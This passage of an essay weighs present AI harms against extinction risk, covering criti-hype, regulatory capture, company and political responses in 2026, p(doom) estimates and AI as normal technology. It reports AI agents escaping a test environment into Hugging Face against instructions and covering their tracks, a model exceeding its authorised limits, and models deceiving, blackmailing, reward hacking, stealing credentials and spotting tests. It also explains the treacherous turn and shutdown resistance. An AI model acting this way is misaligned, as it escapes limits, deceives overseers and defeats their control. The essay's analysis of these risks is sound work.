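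Another source of fear is confusion about the word "autonomy". Engineers call a program autonomous if nobody has to approve each step. People are autonomous in a different sense, because they have interests of their own, can decide what to pursue and can answer for their decisions. A robot lawnmower that works out its own route around a garden is autonomous only in the first sense. Johnson and Verdicchio thought that people hear about the first kind of autonomy, imagine the second, and then expect a machine to want its freedom.

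The remaining source is a mistaken picture of how technology develops. Alarming forecasts tend to go straight from present programs to superintelligence, leaving out the people who would have to fund each step, choose a design and decide where to use it. Johnson and Verdicchio still thought there were good reasons to be anxious about AI, but that those reasons concerned the people who make and deploy it.

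Their point about autonomy is a good reply to films in which computers come to resent their masters, but a weaker one to the more careful arguments for extinction risk. Norbert Wiener's imaginary bottle factory caused damage without having interests of its own. Similarly, Swoboda and colleagues summarise an argument that a capable system would tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal was. Such a system would need to be able to plan, but would not need the kind of autonomy humans have.

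Critics found new examples in 2026 of people blaming machines. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into Hugging Face, and many reports said the AI had "gone rogue". Ball thought this phrase made the AI sound like a serial killer. He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that a report OpenAI had commissioned gave the agents job titles such as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but did not describe the corporations as investigators with ethical obligations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." She pointed out that it had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Its staff could have shut the agents down at any time if they had been watching.

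The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", an arrangement in which people pass the blame along until nobody can be held responsible. It argues that superintelligence is the ultimate example, because the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do. Gebru had made a similar point about ordinary language models in an interview with The Markup, saying that calling them intelligent lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems.

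The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* makes a related complaint, that speculation about machines out of control helps people avoid thinking about machines that work as intended, such as the Israeli army's Lavender. It quotes the writer Richard Seymour's argument that giving machines human powers of action is "always a political act", because the purposes in any technology come from people.

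Mitchell's account is good evidence that OpenAI was careless, but it doesn't show that the agents' behaviour was harmless. Leigh Phillips, who replied to the critics in the socialist magazine Jacobin, stresses that the agents had explicit instructions not to use the web and tried to cover their tracks (Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). A dog that bites a neighbour is dangerous even if its owner is responsible for leaving the gate open. The word "rogue" is misleading mainly when a reporter leaves out OpenAI's carelessness.

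Some people who warn of extinction do hold the makers responsible. Coxon blamed Anthropic and OpenAI by name. Phillips also describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, which would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had a strict new safety regime. Sanders took the extinction warnings seriously and tried to restrict the companies in response. The charge about responsibility is therefore stronger against headlines and company reports than against warnings of extinction in general.

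Some critics go further and argue that nobody needs to do much work on superintelligence, because AI is dangerous only through human failings. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. These critics reason that any AI disaster requires carelessness, greed and poor oversight, that we already have good reasons to reduce these failings, and that reducing them is therefore enough.

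The difficulty is deciding what counts as a failing. Several unconnected research groups might each make a discovery without being reckless, and the discoveries might be dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument could reply that failing to anticipate the combination was itself a human failing. But if every disaster involves a failing by definition, nobody can use the argument to decide which failings to correct. Deciding that might require studying extreme scenarios, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

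### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies the social side of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that wildly exaggerates what a technology can do and so benefits the companies that sell it. Phillips names Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as perhaps the term's leading users in the debate on AI. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they describe chatbots as elaborate autocomplete and argue that the discussion of existential risk is a scam.

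A warning could help a company attract investors and staff. Ball suggests that investors may conclude that a product capable of ending civilisation must be very powerful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI as a member of its Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said they tempt the leading companies because they help to recruit "certain types of folks" (CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026)).

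In the interview with Duran, Gebru says that the executives present themselves as the "good guys" who will bring utopia if they control the "machine god", and predict an apocalypse if anyone else does. This would explain why the same people warn about AI and build it. They could also sincerely believe that somebody will build it anyway and that a careful company should get there first. They would say nearly the same things in either case, so their speeches can't show which explanation is right.

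Critics also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to their own advantage, though these critics disagree about what the companies want. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear in a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The Nation describes the idea as large companies frightening politicians into passing rules that keep competitors out. Safety tests and audits can have this effect because they cost a small company about as much as a large one, which can more easily afford them.

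Gebru uses the same phrase to describe nearly the opposite plan. She thinks the companies want weak rules that they enforce themselves, so they can avoid liability under existing laws. A company's support for a strict law would therefore favor Sacks's version over hers, while a voluntary agreement would favor hers. Sacks also has interests of his own, since technology investors often gain from less regulation.

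### What companies did in 2026

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment.

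The Contrarian suggests that a slowdown might give some companies more time to raise their profits before an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Gebru says that OpenAI and Anthropic were already intensifying the rhetoric because of their coming IPOs and the defence contracts they wanted, and that they are now using it as an excuse not to hold the IPOs. Each of these motives is possible. But if the theory predicts warnings both when a company is about to sell shares and when it is putting off the sale, neither the coming sale nor the delay is evidence for it.

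An agreed slowdown would also benefit the leading companies by making it harder for rivals to catch up. That fits the critics' argument, as does the fact that Anthropic acted alone only on evaluators, which was probably a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down would be.

OpenAI's shelved release is harder to explain as publicity. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A company that used warnings only as publicity would have little reason to give up the sales. Still, OpenAI may have been protecting itself from lawsuits and further embarrassment after the summer's hacking. The fault was also the kind Gebru wants companies to discuss, since a model that exceeds its instructions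 is unreliable.

AI companies have differed in their responses to proposed laws. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law, SB 53, that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the endorsement does not fit the claim that large companies use rules to burden small ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

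Others in the industry have backed Leading the Future, a political fund that has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state law on advanced AI. The fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but in 2025 it had asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. Depending on what it contained, a single national law could be stricter than the state laws or let companies avoid them.

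OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 is hard to explain as an attempt to obtain regulation through fear. The company opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, which the governor vetoed. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling the authorities about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take the complaint as a sign that the company was trying to limit discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be odd if alarm helped its business. It would make more sense if the company wanted to choose which warnings the public hears, and that would partly support the critics.

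The voluntary White House accord of 29 September fits Gebru's version best. Goodman reports that Musk, Amodei, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the heads of Google and Nvidia attended the announcement with Trump. The companies accepted internal controls and an outside auditor, but no court can enforce the agreement, so three weeks after the most widely reported warnings in years they had no new legal duty. The warnings may not be the reason, though. Trump had already rejected guardrails on AI, and Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Because the president opposed binding rules, an unenforceable agreement was likely whatever the executives said about extinction.

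### Employees and outsiders

The claim that companies encourage warnings as publicity does not easily explain why some employees give something up to make them. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, or become fully his. This is good evidence of his sincerity, which Ball does not dispute, but it is not evidence of how likely extinction is.

Employees of AI companies have also raised present harms and extinction together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in extinction. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked the companies not to retaliate against employees who speak publicly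 about risks.

Phillips accepts that suspicion of hype is reasonable after expensive crazes such as cryptocurrency and the metaverse. But he reminds readers that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does come. Many people who want stronger precautions are academics, regulators or whistleblowers, and he mentions Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. Bailey's warning does not support a prediction of extinction, but it does support Phillips's more modest point that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than people who talk of criti-hype acknowledge. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, by another author on the left, draws a similar lesson from the summer's hacking and calls for aggressive regulation.

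Some people in the industry also benefit when the public dismisses the risk of extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A vice president at Google co-wrote the Noema essay. If having something to gain discredits those who warn of extinction, it should discredit these two as well, but people employed by AI companies can be right despite their interests.

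Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests that AI companies have a motive to deny the risks rather than exaggerate them. "Big tobacco lied about lung cancer. Big oil lied about climate change," he told a conference in October 2026, and now "part of big AI says these risks are fake" (RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026)). He put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three. Turner says he left the company over autonomous weapons, a present concern, though he ranks extinction higher. At least in his case, fear of extinction did not prevent action on a present harm.

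Swoboda and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products. The comparison works well for present harms, because an AI company that admits its hiring software is biased may lose customers and face lawsuits, as a cigarette company might. It is weaker for extinction, because an investor might well buy shares in a company whose product sounds powerful enough to be dangerous, whereas the risk of cancer gave smokers no reason to buy cigarettes.

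## The view that the risk of extinction should come first

Many people who put the risk of extinction first think even a modest chance of it justifies that priority. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, are far more certain than most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

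Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't be sure what an AI model will pursue in new circumstances, because they adjust billions of numbers until it does well in training rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, though people later invented sweeteners with no calories. In their view, a superintelligent system with slightly wrong aims could kill people without hating them, just by using up the land, energy and materials they need to live.

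### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation brought this view to a much larger audience. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not an official Anthropic figure.

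Neither man thinks that current models could kill everyone. Coxon told CNN that "Right now there's no risk of extinction", because the models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Hubinger wrote that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*). I. J. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. In November, Coxon told AFP that recursive self-improvement could compress decades of research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027 (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)).

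Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that researchers only have methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour. All three men are well placed to know what people inside the companies believe, but their agreement is weaker evidence about the danger itself, since Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-minded company and probably attracts people who already fear advanced AI. Coxon had worked there for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what it would do as the pressure to win increased.

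Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight. Hinton has compared AI to a charming tiger cub whose owner should worry unless he can be very sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up.

### The size of the loss

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends concern about extinction by appealing to ordinary safety practice. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency rooms, for instance, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests that a technology that threatens the whole species should be at least that safe.

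Price wrote partly in reply to Nature's 2023 editorial against talk of AI doomsday. He thinks that anyone who wants to set the risk aside has to show that it is extremely unlikely. In his view, Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to do so. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) considers two positions that people who dismiss the risk might hold: that it is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both unreasonable.

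This shows that someone should work on the problem, but not that it should come first. A city can take fires seriously without funding its fire brigade before its hospitals. Price himself wants a single community that deals with both short-term and long-term risks.

Nick Bostrom makes a much stronger claim by counting people who have not been born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he uses what he considers a conservative estimate of 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Anyone who accepts this would put almost any reduction in that risk ahead of almost any present harm. But many people think we owe more to those who exist than to those who might, or that failing to create a life harms nobody.

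### No second attempt

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." Many safety rules come from accidents, and Uber changed its software after the fatal crash in Tempe, but nobody would be left to make such changes after an extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers can only practise on systems too weak to defeat them, so they would first face the real problem when failure would be fatal. Similarly, engineers can test a space probe on the ground but can't reach it for repairs after launch. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, told Marketplace that a superhuman system will "break out once, and then it's game over". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.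 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as saying that most people "could" then die, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares make.

The strength of this argument depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems. OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026, and the company contained them and investigated. Coxon calls such events "warning shots". If more capable systems fail in similar ways, companies may have many chances to correct their methods before a failure is fatal. But they will learn much less if a system behaves well only while people can stop it.

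### Preparing before the danger is visible

Bostrom called that possibility a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system with aims its makers would not accept would do best to cooperate while it was weak and act on those aims only once nobody could stop it. Its good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do later. Coxon says that people working with advanced AI now routinely see models recognise when they are being tested, which once seemed like science fiction.

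A technology can also arrive sooner than its inventors expect. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), gives the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. Three years later he oversaw the first one. But experts have also expected breakthroughs that did not come, such as the human-level AI that some researchers of the 1960s predicted within a generation. Fermi's mistake is a reason to prepare early in case dangerous AI arrives soon, but it doesn't show how soon that might be.

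Researchers who prepare early may spend years studying a kind of system that nobody ends up building. Coxon now thinks there is too little time for safety research and that only political action can slow the companies down.

### A comparison with ten years of road deaths

The World Health Organization estimated that road crashes killed 1.19 million people in 2021. At about 1.2 million a year, they would kill 12 million people in ten years. Suppose there is a probability *p* that AI kills all 8 billion people in the same ten years. The expected number of deaths from AI is *p* multiplied by 8 billion, and it equals the number of road deaths when

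*p* = 12 million / 8 billion = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

The break-even probability, at which the expected number of deaths from extinction equals the number of road deaths, is about 1 in 670. At 10 per cent, the bottom of Hubinger's range, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, or about 67 times the number of road deaths. At 1 in 500,000, it is 16,000, fewer than the number of people killed on the roads in a week. These figures include only people alive now. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives are included, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 800 million.

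However, nobody can remove a whole risk. Suppose a sum of money could either prevent a share *r* of road deaths or remove a share *e* of the extinction risk. Spending it on the extinction risk saves more lives on average only if *p* exceeds 0.15 per cent × *r*/*e*.

| Road deaths the money would prevent | Extinction risk it would remove | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.015% |
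| 10% | 10% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.75% |
| 50% | 1% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 75% |

The United Nations aims to halve road deaths by 2030, and governments know of measures that work, such as helmets and lower speed limits. By contrast, nobody knows how much a given programme would reduce the risk of extinction. Some programmes might increase it. For example, a method for making models more obedient could also make them more profitable and speed up the race to build better ones. But a thousand researchers on a neglected problem may achieve more than a thousand extra researchers on a familiar one.

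People's estimates of *p* fall on both sides of every break-even figure in the table, so the calculation does not settle which risk should come first and is more useful for finding out what they disagree about. Two people who both put *p* at 5 per cent would choose differently if one thought the money could remove a tenth of the risk and the other thought a hundredth. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI, so someone who expected AI to cure major diseases would have to count the deaths a slowdown might cause.

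### Whether putting extinction first means neglecting present harms

Most people who hold this view deny that they neglect present harms. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's remark that decisions made now may heavily constrain those available later. Hinton said in 2023 that bias and discrimination needed to be confronted urgently. At a San Francisco picnic for people worried about advanced AI, Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace that companies should be liable for harm, like "people who are managing dangerous animals".

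People who care about both still have to decide which gets the next grant. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that unrestricted altruism is so rare that we shouldn't "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". He was writing about charity in general, but a researcher who studies biased software could reasonably suspect that he would count her work among those projects.

Some also think that attention to present harms hinders work on safety. They complain that the term "AI safety" has come to include stopping chatbots from making offensive remarks, and a few, including Yudkowsky, have half-jokingly called their own concern "AI notkilleveryoneism". They worry that a company could fix the faults its customers notice, call its models safe, and make no progress on controlling a superintelligence. This is plausible, but it needs the same kind of evidence as the opposite claim,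 that attention to extinction distracts from present harms.

### Personal estimates and surveys of researchers

AI researchers use "p(doom)" to mean their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some people count only extinction as a catastrophe, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

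| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | All humans killed within ten years |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No figure | "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust |

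Surveys are a better guide to what the field as a whole believes, since journalists tend to quote the boldest estimates. In a 2022 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nolan reports that the median answer was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. AI Impacts got the same two medians from a larger survey in 2023, which Grace and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

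Those two medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two questions in the 2023 survey, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the wording evidently affects the answers. The survey's date forecasts had a similar problem. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but on average they did not expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2116.

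The 5 and 10 per cent figures also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Aaron Scher of MIRI therefore overstates the median view when he tells the broadcaster TVW that it is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make the respondents experts in forecasting or in what could kill everyone.

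### Probabilities without a track record

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long warned that companies do not have good control over their AI systems, but he is much less worried about extinction. The Taipei Times (2023) quoted him as saying he was not very concerned about it, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that some of what Coxon said was true, some speculative, and some outside his expertise. Marcus thought Coxon could testify to how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think but had exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon.

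Others object to the numbers themselves. Talking Points Memo argues that researchers have no framework for assigning such probabilities, and cites Marcus's point that most of them know little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He thinks that when a lead scientist at Anthropic says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate. Hinton also doubts the numbers, including his own, and told CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess".

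Price replies that people often have to make decisions without good statistics, and that doing nothing is also a decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. However, they had worked on the shuttle itself and had data from earlier flights, whereas nobody has data on a superintelligence. Price accepts that AI experts have a less direct link to the danger than the engineers had.

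Price also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could demand anything by inventing a large enough disaster. He thinks it does not apply because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers critics who accept those probabilities as at least roughly informed, but Gold does not accept them.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. At the current rate, about 94 million people would die on the roads by 2100, which raises the break-even probability to about 1.2 per cent. The experts' estimate is above that figure and the superforecasters' is below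 it, so even people who have spent months on the question can disagree about which risk is larger.

### The demand for evidence

Sara Hooker, a former Google AI researcher who co-founded Adaption, told NDTV in September 2026 that extinction "largely" isn't a credible risk. She asked why people were so focused on one future event and "not anchored to the evidence". She recalled that Sam Altman had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though it now seems quaint. The false alarm is a good reason to distrust a company's judgment about its own products, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence because OpenAI was mostly worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake text.

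No one could have direct evidence of extinction before it happened, so those who fear it cite smaller failures. According to the Financial Express, researchers at Anthropic have seen models deceive people in stress tests and use blackmail in simulations. One model, trained in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its reward system, broke out of a simulated test environment and stole credentials. These experiments show that training can produce behaviour its designers did not want, but not that a system could defeat every attempt to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

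The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the trend may not continue that far, because intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. Any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that at some point later models will exceed people. That is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be compared at all, but an AI more intelligent than people might still have to wait for the results of slow experiments.

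Hooker also objects to the proposed slowdown. She thinks it would be "largely a cosmetic statement" because powerful models are already widely available, and she asks why a few large companies should set the pace for everyone else. Both points could be right even if the risk of extinction were high. Hubinger and Coxon might reply to the first that the models already available are not the ones they fear.

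### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes can kill. Hospitals and regulators would then have time to notice and correct failures, which undermines the claim that people will get only one attempt.

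Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems without solving alignment. People can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it off, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. They think a system that followed its instructions so literally that it caused disasters would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it an important one. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the obvious counterexample, since that system would deliberately do the small tasks well. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception speculative and treat it as an engineering problem to study.

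"AI as Normal Technology" bases its policy advice on the view that AI will resemble earlier technologies. It recommends making society more resilient to many kinds of failure rather than restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies. Such restrictions would concentrate power and could leave everyone exposed to one company's mistake, so they could do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Someone who fears extinction would reply that resilience is useless against a system that nobody can stop.

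In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who think superintelligence could arrive within years. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI could arrive.

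Much of that disagreement concerns research inside AI companies. An AI system that improves other AI systems can do so before hospitals or factories adopt it, so the slow spread of electricity may be a poor guide to its progress. But it would still need computing power and experiments, and it might learn some necessary things only from the use of AI in the wider world. If those needs slow progress, people may have years to correct mistakes. Coxon warns that highly dangerous systems could arrive by the end of 2027.

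## The view that the two concerns share causes and remedies

Many people who want to join the two concerns think the same pressures cause both kinds of harm. They do not have to agree on when superintelligence might arrive, or whether it will. A company that rushes to sell a hiring program without testing it for bias might also rush to release a far more capable system without checking that anyone can shut it down. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that both communities want to address. Both communities also seem to fear that design flaws will be harder to correct later.

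A common cause does not guarantee a common remedy. Smoking causes both heart disease and lung cancer, so quitting helps prevent both, but unblocking an artery does nothing about a tumour. Each proposal for joining the two concerns therefore needs its own defence.

### Replacing the labels

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" do not show why people work on a problem. One researcher may study present systems because she thinks living people should come first, and another because he thinks advanced AI is too hard to predict. An argument that superintelligence could arrive soon might change his mind but not hers.

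Prunkl and Whittlestone would replace the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with a separate scale for each of the four things the labels mix: capabilities, the timing of impacts, certainty and extremity. Hiring software and autonomous weapons both usually count as near-term issues, but they fall at quite different points on these scales.

| Scale | Hiring software | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
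| Capabilities | Current AI is enough | Current AI can home in on a radar signal; recognising a soldier who is trying to surrender might take much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | Immediate for a rejected applicant; lasting for decades if whole groups earn less | Immediate for the people a weapon hits; lasting for decades if countries start an arms race |
| Certainty | Fairly high, because testers can compare the scores of equally qualified people | High for deaths in a strike; low for whether such weapons make wars more common |
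| Extremity | Serious for many individuals, but not a threat to human survival | Anything from one death to mass killing |

Two people who work on autonomous weapons could have less in common with each other than either has with someone who studies hiring. One might investigate a strike that has already happened, while the other might study how swarms of future weapons could accidentally start a war.

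The scales also show that neither label covers the long-term effects of AI that already exists. For example, surveillance with today's cameras might permanently change how much privacy people expect. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who place most of their own work in this area, say that researchers have neglected it.

Even with better descriptions, researchers usually have to choose between preventing the most extreme outcomes, which involves a good deal of speculation, and studying smaller harms, for which there is solid evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be central to the division between the communities. They also acknowledge that a belief in helping the worst-off first could by itself decide someone's priorities, but their scales leave out who suffers a harm and who profits from it.

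Other labels cause problems too. Bristow and colleagues point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, biased police software is not a safety problem even for the people it harms. "Ethics" is an odd name for one side, since concern for future generations is also an ethical view. "Misalignment" can be a euphemism when someone has unfairly lost a job or a loan because of a program.

### Research that could help with both

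In a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into two camps a mistake and asked researchers to pay more attention to the connections between them. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger cite that article to support their claim that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics.

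"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" examines 29 research topics, including how a machine can shut down safely or hand control to a person. Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alarm too late for the safety driver to take over. A method that reliably warned people early enough would prevent some road deaths, and a more advanced version might help people keep control of far more capable systems.

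Critch and Krueger also warn that a method may work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones, which would give people a false sense of security. For example, an auditor can test a hiring program for discrimination by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. This works because the program treats a test application like any other. The same kind of audit can be poor evidence about loss of control, because a system might behave well only during tests.

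Government can also connect the two concerns. Critch and Krueger think that problems with fairness and accountability, which rarely threaten anyone's physical safety today, could become matters of survival if AI grows much more powerful. If the public cannot find out why a program refused someone a loan, it is badly prepared to supervise a program that runs an army.

Baum wanted to reconcile the factions he described in 2018, and he cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of research that both could support. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, and that people from both factions had praised the paper. But the paper left fairness and privacy to other researchers, so its popularity shows that the factions could agree on preventing accidents, which is easier than agreeing on discrimination.

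Baum also wanted to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work on society. He advised starting with present harms, because more researchers and politicians were interested in them. He argued that some of the people this attracted might later come to care about future generations, and that the habit of caring might last until advanced AI arrived.

This plan could help both sides, but it treats concern about discrimination partly as a way of recruiting people to another cause. Researchers who have spent years studying biased software might not welcome that. Baum's assumption about politicians also proved unreliable, since the British government put the dangers of the most advanced models first at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

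### Supporting the same law for different reasons

People can support the same law for different reasons. One person may want to protect a forest because of its owls and another because it prevents floods, and both can vote for the same bill. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Algorithm audits and limits on military AI are among the measures that could attract support both from people who fear artificial general intelligence and from people concerned with the ethics of systems already in use.

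Stix and Maas recognise that such agreements are brittle and may be only a stopgap. The parties may also settle for principles so vague that nobody has to give anything up. Suppose a law requires audits and pays for 100 days of an auditor's time. Someone has to divide those days between testing loan software for racial bias and testing whether an advanced model can evade its controls. The law's supporters never had to settle that question, and they may disagree about it as soon as the law passes.

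Following the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, Baum suggests that legislators could keep laws from going out of date by using general terms, such as a duty to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society. That wording would cover both a scoring program and a superintelligence, but vagueness is a risk here too. A judge would have little guidance on what the law required of either, and a company could claim that almost any design complied.

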